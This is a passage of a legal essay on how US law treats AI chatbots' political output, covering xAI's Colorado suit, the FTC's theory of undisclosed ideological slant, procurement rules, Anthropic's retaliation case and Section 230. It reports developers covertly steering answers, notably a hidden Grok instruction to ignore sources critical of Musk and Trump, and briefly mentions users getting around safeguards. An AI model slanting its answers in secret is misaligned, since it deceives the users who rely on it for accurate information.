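The more serious objection is that the law did not cover political conversation. It applied to AI used in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care, which Mekelburg calls high-stakes decisions in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. A user who asks Grok about immigration is not making such a decision. To bring Grok within the law, xAI pointed out that recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers to process documents. This may be enough to let xAI sue, but a ranking of job applicants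 is a poor example of a company expressing its political views. The exception for diversity doesn't help much either, because it permits something and does not require Grok to say anything.

xAI has a better argument in how developers build these systems. The same model may screen résumés and answer questions about affirmative action, so training that changes how it treats applicants could also change what it tells everyone else. Whether this would happen is a question of fact. The separate version of Grok for businesses suggests that xAI could confine at least some changes to the customers who make hiring decisions.

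On 24 April the United States joined the suit on xAI's side. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the Justice Department relied on equal protection. It argued that companies would watch for unequal results between groups and adjust their systems to remove them, which would mean treating people differently by race or sex. This argument does not depend on whether Grok's output is speech, so the department could challenge Colorado's law without taking a position on that question.

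Three days later a magistrate judge halted enforcement, with the agreement of both xAI and Colorado. Weiser may not investigate any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. The injunction would block the law while the case continues, and xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to request it. The halt also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

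Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May. PPC Land (2026) reports that the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, sets disclosure and consumer-rights rules for automated decisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on the detailed rules. By mid-November, the docket showed no request for an injunction. No judge has decided whether either law violates the First Amendment, and xAI may have to rewrite its complaint to challenge the new law.

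### Hidden slant as false advertising

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which singled out Colorado's law. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), the order also provided for an AI Litigation Task Force. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Section 7 relied on an existing statute, the Federal Trade Commission Act. The section gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, 90 days to explain when the Act overrides "State laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

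The FTC answered on 1 July 2026, well after the deadline, with a proposed policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy". In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that companies that distort outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives" could be deceiving consumers in violation of Section 5 of the Act. Both of its commissioners voted to seek public comment.

The FTC's theory starts with advertising. Under a test the agency has used since the 1980s, a company deceives people if a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. According to PPC Land, the FTC applied this test to chatbots by reasoning that developers have told the public for years that their systems try to give the best answer they can, and that people came to rely on such claims. It cited Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe,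 accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". If a developer then secretly trains its model to put some other goal ahead of accuracy, the product no longer matches what the developer advertised.

The FTC's theory of deception excludes wrong answers that result from a model's technical limits or a shortage of resources. Its example of deception is a developer that trains a model to override correct facts to make up for what the developer considers "historical injustices". The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC listed several possible motives for steering, including state law, public pressure and the developer's own policy preferences. As written, the theory covers slants to the left and to the right.

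A developer can avoid liability by telling users about its other goals, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the product departs from what people expect, the more prominent the disclosure has to be. This approach would let developers choose their models' politics but forbid them from hiding those politics, which makes it much easier to defend than the hypothetical law requiring even-handedness.

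Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump would fit the theory fairly well. It was deliberate and hidden, and an investigator could prove its wording without deciding who spreads the most misinformation, though xAI could again blame the employee who wrote it. A general lean to the left or right would be much harder to prosecute, because the FTC would need a standard of accuracy to measure it against and proof that somebody intended it.

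The FTC's argument about Colorado is less convincing. It argued that a developer might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination, and then hide this from its customers. Since a state cannot require a company to deceive people, the FTC considers such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with federal law. But the FTC also says disclosure cures the deception, so a developer could apparently comply with both laws by telling its customers what it had changed. ICLE likewise knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.

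It was also somewhat unclear which Colorado law the FTC meant. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that the state had already repealed the disputed law. The FTC acknowledged the revision in a footnote but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

### The comments

Civil-liberties groups objected to any federal agency judging the accuracy of political answers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, wrote that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The libertarian Cato Institute made the same complaint, asking how the FTC would decide what counts as "the best possible output" or an "ideologically motivated" distortion. It also compared the proposal to a warning the agency sent in February 2026 about Apple News's selection of stories.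 That comparison is worrying because a news service's choice of stories is a clear example of editorial discretion.

Consumer and civil-rights groups attacked a different assumption, that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center denies this in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. Its objection is often right. If a hiring tool underrates qualified women, for example, correcting that error makes the tool more accurate. In harder cases, a prediction is accurate on average but still leads to unequal results, and there the FTC's concern is at least coherent. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), joined by eight other organisations, also asked the FTC to withdraw the statement.

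The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic to the proposal's premise. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that as people come to depend on AI for information and advice, the integrity of these systems "becomes a consumer protection issue". One can accept this and still doubt that the FTC should decide which answers are distorted.

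ICLE agreed that the FTC has authority over AI companies and may prosecute false advertising, but it doubted that developers have promised what the FTC says they promised. It found no claim of complete neutrality in the policies it examined. OpenAI writes that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and xAI tells Grok users in its terms not to rely on the chatbot's answers as truth. ICLE thinks a court might dismiss "truth-seeking" as puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague for anyone to rely on.

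These disclaimers answer only part of the FTC's case, because they warn users that a chatbot makes mistakes, not that its developer has deliberately slanted its answers. ICLE argues more convincingly that the FTC would need evidence of what reasonable people expect, since many users may already assume that a chatbot's answers reflect the politics of the company that made it.

The FTC could also face a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment protects advertising less than political speech and doesn't protect misleading advertising, so the agency may punish a false promise about a chatbot, but may not use that promise as a pretext for punishing the political views in the chatbot's output. ICLE notes that the FTC quoted a White House claim that states want to "insert left-wing ideology" into AI. If the agency then pursued only developers whose models leaned left, those developers would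 have a good argument that it was discriminating by viewpoint.

The statement is not final. When the FTC released it, Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, stressed that the agency could still change it, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to apply an existing law and would create no new duty. ICLE expects courts to give it little deference.

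### May the government make developers disclose?

The FTC's theory encourages disclosure but does not directly order it. A legislature could require every developer to publish facts about its model. This too is compelled speech, but courts more readily uphold laws that make a business give customers factual information about what it sells.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. It lets the government require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. A stricter test, from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), applies to many other rules on commercial speech. The state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Both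 tests are far easier to pass than strict scrutiny.

xAI brought this question to court in *X.AI v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's Assembly Bill 2013. Since January 2026 that law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, among them where the data came from, whether it includes personal or copyrighted material, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it and why. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' opinions indirectly by making it reveal what they had learned from.

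On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found nothing in the law's text to suggest that California wanted to change anyone's output. Buyers might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Some might also use the training data summaries to avoid models they suspected of political bias, which Bernal thought they were entitled to do.

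Bernal was inclined to think the law would pass the lenient *Zauderer* test, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He held that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win even under *Central Hudson*. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win if later evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required too much. xAI has appealed, according to Simpson (2026).

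It is also of little help with disclosures that come closer to politics. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case brought by Musk's social media company, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled on a different law. California had told platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Applying strict scrutiny, the court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies state their opinions on contested subjects.

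These two rulings leave room between them for some useful rules about political steering. Requiring a developer to publish its system prompt is arguably a demand for factual disclosure, because the document already exists. The developer would answer that its instructions on political topics are editorial guidelines, which no state could make a newspaper publish. Requiring it to label its chatbot "left-leaning" would be much harder to defend, because people disagree about where the centre is. Requiring it to publish the results of a named test might be a workable compromise, because it would report a score without endorsing the test's definition of neutrality.

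### Does a promise of neutrality cost more than silence?

Under the FTC's theory, a company faces less legal risk from an openly partisan chatbot than from a secretly partisan one. A company that markets an assistant as conservative has told its customers what they are getting. The theory also discourages hidden instructions, since a leaked prompt would be strong evidence of deception.

It carries more risk for developers that try to be neutral and say so. Suppose a developer advertises that its model favours no party, tests the model, finds that it leans left and releases it anyway. The FTC can compare that specific claim with the product, and the test results suggest that the company knew the claim was false. A competitor that promised only "helpful answers" and never tested its model would be harder to pursue. Even if its model leaned just as far, the company could say that the slant was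 unintended and was one of the technical limits that the FTC has set aside.

Silence would not fully protect that competitor. The FTC finds an implied promise of accuracy in the whole industry's advertising, and an omission can be deceptive too. But no court has accepted this reasoning for chatbots, and it is harder to prove what customers assumed than to quote an advertisement. For now, a company's lawyers would probably prefer the term "truth-seeking" to "politically neutral", and would be uneasy about publishing a neutrality score that the next version of the model might not match.

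A developer can reduce the risk by making a narrower promise. It could say that it trains its model to present both parties' arguments fairly, describe how it tests for this, and publish the failures along with the successes. Because that promise concerns the company's conduct, the company can keep it even when some answers turn out slanted. Saying nothing would still have an advantage unless every developer had a duty to disclose. A company that had never tested its model would then have to test it or admit that it hadn't.

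## Can the government get by contract or pressure what it could not order?

A government that may not order every chatbot to be politically neutral can still refuse to buy one that isn't. The First Amendment restrains the government most when it regulates what private people say, and far less when it is a customer. An agency that buys a chatbot to draft its letters may insist that they reflect official policy, because the letters are the government's own speech and the government may take sides when it speaks. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court extended this freedom to services the government pays for, upholding rules that stopped family-planning clinics from counselling patients about abortion within a federally funded programme.

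The clinics in *Rust* could still discuss abortion outside that programme. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down a broader condition, which required groups that took federal money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. It did so because the condition governed what the groups said on their own time and with their own money. By the same logic, an agency may set political requirements for the model it buys, but may not make the contract depend on the output of the company's public chatbot. In a 1996 case about a Kansas rubbish collector who had criticised the county commissioners, the Court held that the First Amendment also limits the government's power to punish contractors for their opinions, though judges must weigh the contractors' rights against the government's interests as a customer.

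Officials can also apply pressure without a law or a contract. The National Rifle Association alleged that after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, pressed insurers to drop the group and offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations if it did. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use the power of their office to coerce a private company into suppressing speech. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the tone of the message, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

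### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

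Under the second principle, developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. So the rule covers only political steering that is deliberate and hidden. A slant absorbed from a model's training text would not break it, although an agency could still complain that the model wasn't neutral. A vendor can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results.

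This option makes the order much milder than its title. Rozenshtein, a law professor, said in a podcast that disclosure took "a lot of the sting" out of the neutrality requirement (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025, *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*). The requirement would apparently allow Grok's published instruction of July 2025 to assume that media viewpoints are biased, as long as the civil servants using Grok could read it, but would not allow the hidden instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

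The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December, three weeks late. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must include contract terms on the principles in every new request for a language model, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, though the memorandum encourages agencies to apply the guidance to those systems where they can.

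At a minimum, a vendor must supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data "card", which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more, especially if the public will use the chatbot. It can request the system prompt, the results of political bias tests, or a list of changes the developer made to comply with any other government's rules, which would include those of a state such as Colorado. The memorandum tells agencies to make these requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model.

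For contracts signed in 2026, agencies apply the rule mainly through documents. The memorandum does not prescribe a neutrality test or a standard clause, so each agency has to decide what counts as compliance. Hickok (2026) criticised it in March for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A developer can probably meet the minimum without ever testing its model's political leanings, because the list does not require such a test.

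### A model for one buyer or for everyone

Rozenshtein defends the order on the ground that it applies only to the models agencies buy. A company could sell "Woke GPT" to the public and a different model to the government. He concluded that the order is "likely constitutional", in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*. He has since joined Anthropic, according to the author note in *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order*, which he wrote with Frazier and Kraus. The R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* also finds little conflict with the First Amendment, because the order doesn't directly regulate how anyone makes or uses a model.

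According to the Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), changes that a company makes to please federal buyers will also reach the applications it sells to the public. For example, a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change would get much the same answer as an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency.

Who is right depends partly on engineering. Rozenshtein thinks developers have little control over the politics a model learns from most of the internet, so they will comply by changing the system prompt, which they can easily vary from one customer to the next. He concedes that if the order changed what ordinary users read, the First Amendment argument against it would be stronger. Some evidence supports his view. xAI already sells businesses a version of Grok without the public chatbot's instructions, and Anthropic offers national security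 agencies a separate set of models called Claude Gov. But developers also set a model's political tendencies when they train it on raters' preferences, and maintaining two separately trained models costs more than maintaining two prompts, so a company might well train one model for all its customers that satisfies the most demanding one.

Even then, a court might not hold the government responsible. The HIV groups faced an explicit demand about their own speech, whereas here the company would have chosen to apply the change more widely to save money. A challenger would probably need evidence that officials wanted that wider effect. At the signing, the president encouraged "all American companies" to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). His remark is a little evidence of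 that aim, but encouragement is lawful under *Vullo*.

The critics' other complaint is vagueness. The civil-liberties group CDT told Axios that neutrality is an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use to promote its own ideology. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) describes the result as "coerced ideological compliance", because developers have to guess what will satisfy the buyer. But vagueness is a weaker legal objection to a purchasing rule than to a criminal law. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted a standard as loose as "decency" for arts grants because the government was acting as a patron.

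CDT's Samir Jain also argued, in a story carried by Jewish World Review, that the order itself is politically one-sided. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism among the ideas to keep out of models, but no ideas associated with the right. Rozenshtein would answer that the list appears only in the preamble, and that the operative sections read as if someone else had written them. That is a fair reading of the text, and the budget office's edit supports it. But the agency heads who judge compliance answer to the president who signed the preamble, and a vendor that may have to pay to remove its own model will take the preamble seriously.

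The Brennan Center was more worried about pressure outside the formal procedure. If a chatbot's answer offended the administration and went viral, officials might threaten the company's contracts to force a change. That could violate the First Amendment, but the company might give in rather than spend years in court.

### Anthropic's case against the Department of War

Seven months later the government did use its purchasing power to punish an AI developer, Anthropic, but the dispute was over weapons and surveillance rather than the politics of a chatbot's answers. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had used Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

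At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a status Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, or perhaps invoke a different law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the formal designation followed on 3 March.

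Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). On 27 August, she decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

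To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without that activity. It argued that this was a contract dispute and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence.

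Lin did not believe the government's justification. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government gave Anthropic a security clearance and praised Claude. In the only memorandum that justified the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin cited *Vullo* for the point that officials can't avoid the First Amendment by saying they are targeting business relationships.

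The government also asked for the more lenient balancing test that courts apply when the government acts as a customer. Lin held that it had acted as a sovereign, because permanently barring a company from all federal work and telling thousands of private firms to shun it goes beyond an ordinary contract decision such as choosing another supplier. She added that the government would lose under the lenient test too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, though Lin wrote that precedent had already settled the question.

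### What the ruling protects

Lin held that Anthropic's statements were protected speech, including Amodei's public criticism and the company's explanations, in public and to the department, of why it was keeping its two limits. She did not hold that Claude's output is speech, or that a developer has a constitutional right to sell a model with limits. The usage policy was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Both sides agreed that the department could choose a supplier without such a policy. In a footnote, Lin left undecided the company's separate claim that the government had discriminated by content and viewpoint.

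A developer that lost its contracts because of its chatbot's answers would therefore have a harder case. Amodei's essays and interviews were clearly his own speech, but the developer would have to prove that the chatbot's answers were its own protected activity, which again raises Justice Barrett's question of how closely a machine's decisions reflect human choices. Having openly steered the chatbot would help the company prove this. If it never intended the slant, it would lack that support, but it might still argue that officials had punished it for opinions they wrongly attributed to it.

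Anthropic also won on due process and on the statute that Hegseth had used. It lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using Claude. Lin found that the company had mentioned the relevant purchasing statutes only in passing, and that exceeding the authority a statute grants does not by itself violate the Constitution. Anthropic also lost against several agencies, because they had done nothing or had taken only temporary steps.

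The government appealed the March injunction. At both sides' request, the federal appeals court in California paused that appeal until the one in Washington rules on a parallel designation under a second statute. The Washington court refused Anthropic emergency relief on 8 April. According to Calvert (2026), *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, it was unwilling to make the military keep "an unwanted vendor" during a conflict. After the August ruling, the government signalled another appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

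Anthropic had unusually good evidence of motive because the president and the secretary had stated theirs publicly. Tech Policy Press' *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* warns that when officials use routine powers over contracts and clearances against a speaker, the difference between what they say and what they do can hide the violation. It describes the same method in the administration's treatment of law firms and universities. Calvert notes that Hegseth and Trump could have ended the contract and done nothing more. An official who did that and kept quiet would be very hard to sue, even if a chatbot's politics had been the real reason.

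### Missouri's letters

In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, pressured developers without buying anything from them. His office wrote to the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a prompt that asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst "specifically in regards to antisemitism". Brookings reports that his office accused the companies' models of bias because they had put Trump last. The office wondered how a chatbot trained on objective facts "could arrive at such a conclusion".

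Such a ranking is a matter of opinion, and a state could not punish a newspaper for publishing it. Under *Vullo*, Bailey was free to say that the chatbots were wrong. Whether his letters amounted to coercion depends on how the companies could reasonably read them. An attorney general can investigate and sue, so even a polite question from one carries some threat, and the accusation concerned a viewpoint on a named politician. But officials also write such letters to gather facts or attract attention, and a court would want to see a threatened consequence before calling them coercion. The letters did allege possible deceptive business practices under Missouri law, which suggests that the consequence would be a lawsuit. The FTC's later proposed statement about undisclosed slant uses much the same deception theory.

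A company that wants to avoid more letters like this can easily train its model to decline to rank presidents. Nobody would have ordered the change, and users would be unlikely to learn why the chatbot declines.

### What a government supplier gains and risks

Under the written rules, a developer that depends on public contracts benefits mostly from paperwork and disclosure. It can steer its model and still sell it to the government, provided that federal users can see the instructions and the answers remain truthful. The benefit of testing for political bias is less certain, because good scores may help the developer win a contract for a public-facing chatbot, but the agency can use poor scores as a reason to demand corrections.

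Suppliers have an unwritten incentive to avoid offending the people who award the contracts. Anthropic won its injunction within three weeks of suing, but by then more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm, and it estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to win in court. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

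## Does Section 230 shield the company?

A private person can also object to what a chatbot writes, usually by suing the company for damages. If the law treated the chatbot's answer as someone else's content, the company could defeat many such suits with Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services. That protection does not depend on whether the First Amendment covers the output. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*, many legal experts think a chatbot's text is the company's own, which would put it outside the statute. No court had squarely decided the question by late 2026.

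### Why Congress passed the statute

In 1995 a New York court considered whether Prodigy, an early online service, was liable for an anonymous post that accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy had rules for its message boards, software that screened for offensive words, and volunteers who removed posts. The court held that these efforts made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. Four years earlier, another court had treated CompuServe, a competitor that reviewed nothing, more like a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or should know what it is selling.

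So a service that tried to remove bad posts took on more risk than one that ignored them. Ignoring them also carried some risk, FIRE explains, because anyone could notify the service about a post. The service then had to investigate, delete the post or risk a lawsuit. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote what became Section 230 to remove these incentives.

Section 230's main provision bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

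### The three steps

*Ryan v. X Corp.* shows how courts apply Section 230's main provision (Goldman, 2024, *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230*). Jeremy Ryan, who sold digital art, sued X for suspending seven of his accounts. Judge William Orrick found that X was "inarguably" an online service. He then found that most of Ryan's claims treated X as a publisher, because publishers decide what to exclude. The content on the accounts came from Ryan, so it was information from "another" provider. Section 230 therefore barred those claims.

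Ryan also pointed out that X moderates with AI. Orrick answered that the posts were Ryan's whether a person or a program suspended him, and that nothing in the statute removes protection from a company for using a generative model to moderate.

A chatbot company should pass the first step easily, because many people use its service online and the statute's definitions also cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". The second step depends on the claim. A defamation suit plainly treats the company as a publisher or speaker, but a suit over a defective design or a broken promise may not. In August 2025, for example, a federal court in Rhode Island let a man sue the maker of a police tip line over its design after someone used it to send false tips about him. Goldman considers that ruling wrong in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. The FTC's theory about undisclosed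 slant would probably avoid Section 230 at this step too, because it concerns what developers say in their own advertising.

The third step is the difficult one for generated text. The company has the burden of proving that somebody else provided the information. A plaintiff can therefore survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that put the defence in dispute, as the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (2026) explains.

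### How much may a service add?

Read literally, the words "in part" could deny every website protection, since every website formats and arranges what its users write. Courts have therefore asked whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Roommates.com required people seeking a shared home to disclose their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose their preferences from menus. Housing groups called this illegal discrimination. The court denied immunity for those answers because the site required them, but granted it for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked.

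The judges also gave the example of a website that edits a user's message. The website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling, but loses it if it deletes "not" from a message saying that a person did not steal an artwork, because that edit makes the message defamatory.

In a related line of cases, courts have protected "neutral tools", features that help users communicate whatever they choose. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued a website after her son died from drugs he had arranged to buy there. The Ninth Circuit held that the site's recommendations and notifications helped other people communicate and were not content themselves.

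A service can lose Section 230 protection without writing anything. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against EZ Lynk, which runs an app store for car software, at an early stage of a government suit. The government alleged that the company had recruited and worked with developers whose apps defeat emissions controls. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers. But the court focused on the company's alleged help with the unlawful feature, and a chatbot's political lean is not unlawful.

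### What courts have decided about generated text

The closest rulings concern advertisements. On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California decided two cases about fraudulent Facebook and Instagram ads for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool that rewrites ad text with generative AI. Seeborg's opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes at length, describes a test in which a Reuters journalist asked for an ad about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". Seeborg wrote that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, but that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

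In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had put financial advisers' names and faces in similar ads. The advisers sued Meta, alleging only that its algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of their claims, because the scammers alone had created the fraud and Meta's tools were "content neutral on their own".

The two decisions distinguish writing from distributing, and a chatbot's main function is to write. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says one could read *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new a model produces, as opposed to text it copies word for word. But Seeborg was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and he found only a factual dispute about Meta's role. Another judge of the same court had reached the same result for the same reason in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a suit by a businessman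 whom scammers had impersonated in cryptocurrency ads.

*Bouck* ended before it reached the evidence stage. Seeborg at first let the investors proceed with claims for aiding fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment (Tushnet 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the ads. Meta then argued that, if so, the suit was really about false statements in the sale of securities, and a federal statute bars class actions of that kind under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case in June, and a colleague followed his ruling in two similar cases in July.

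None of these cases involved a chatbot's reply to a user. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), published in August by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls Section 230's treatment of such output an issue of "first impression", meaning that no court has yet decided it. According to Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google made three arguments for dismissing the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over its chatbots, and none was based on Section 230.

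Courts may consider AI-generated images before they consider AI-generated text. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). In July, a San José judge was still considering whether to halt a proposed class action over Grok's images while xAI tried to move it to Texas (KQED, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

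Section 230 has become less useful even to the companies it covers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) rejected Meta's argument that a company may appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection, holding that the statute is a defence against liability and not a right to avoid a lawsuit. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that early dismissal was the statute's main benefit. A developer denied Section 230 protection in California may now have to go through discovery and a trial before an appeals court reviews the denial.

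### Whose words are they?

Justice Neil Gorsuch made the best-known statement against immunity in 2023, during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, which "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Those verbs come from the statute's definition of the software it covers. The remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

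Cox, who helped write the statute, took the same position that year. He told The Washington Post that if ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Judges give limited weight to what a former legislator says decades later, but his reading follows the definition closely, since a service that helped create the content is one of that content's providers.

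The main counterargument is that other people provided the information, because a model only rearranges words it learned from their text. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, an article by a lawyer for Starbuck, repeats law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people also speak by rearranging words they have read and heard, and they are still liable for libel. The article adds that the counterargument should fail when the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. This seems right, because the statute protects information that someone else provided. If a chatbot is the first to claim that a senator embezzled money, nobody else provided that information, even though the model learned the word "embezzled" from other people's text.

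A company might instead blame the user, who asked for the text and may have tricked the model into producing it. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, told Brown that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. That is a good argument about fault, but it doesn't fit the third step well. The definition covers anyone responsible "in part", so the company can be a provider even if the user is one too.

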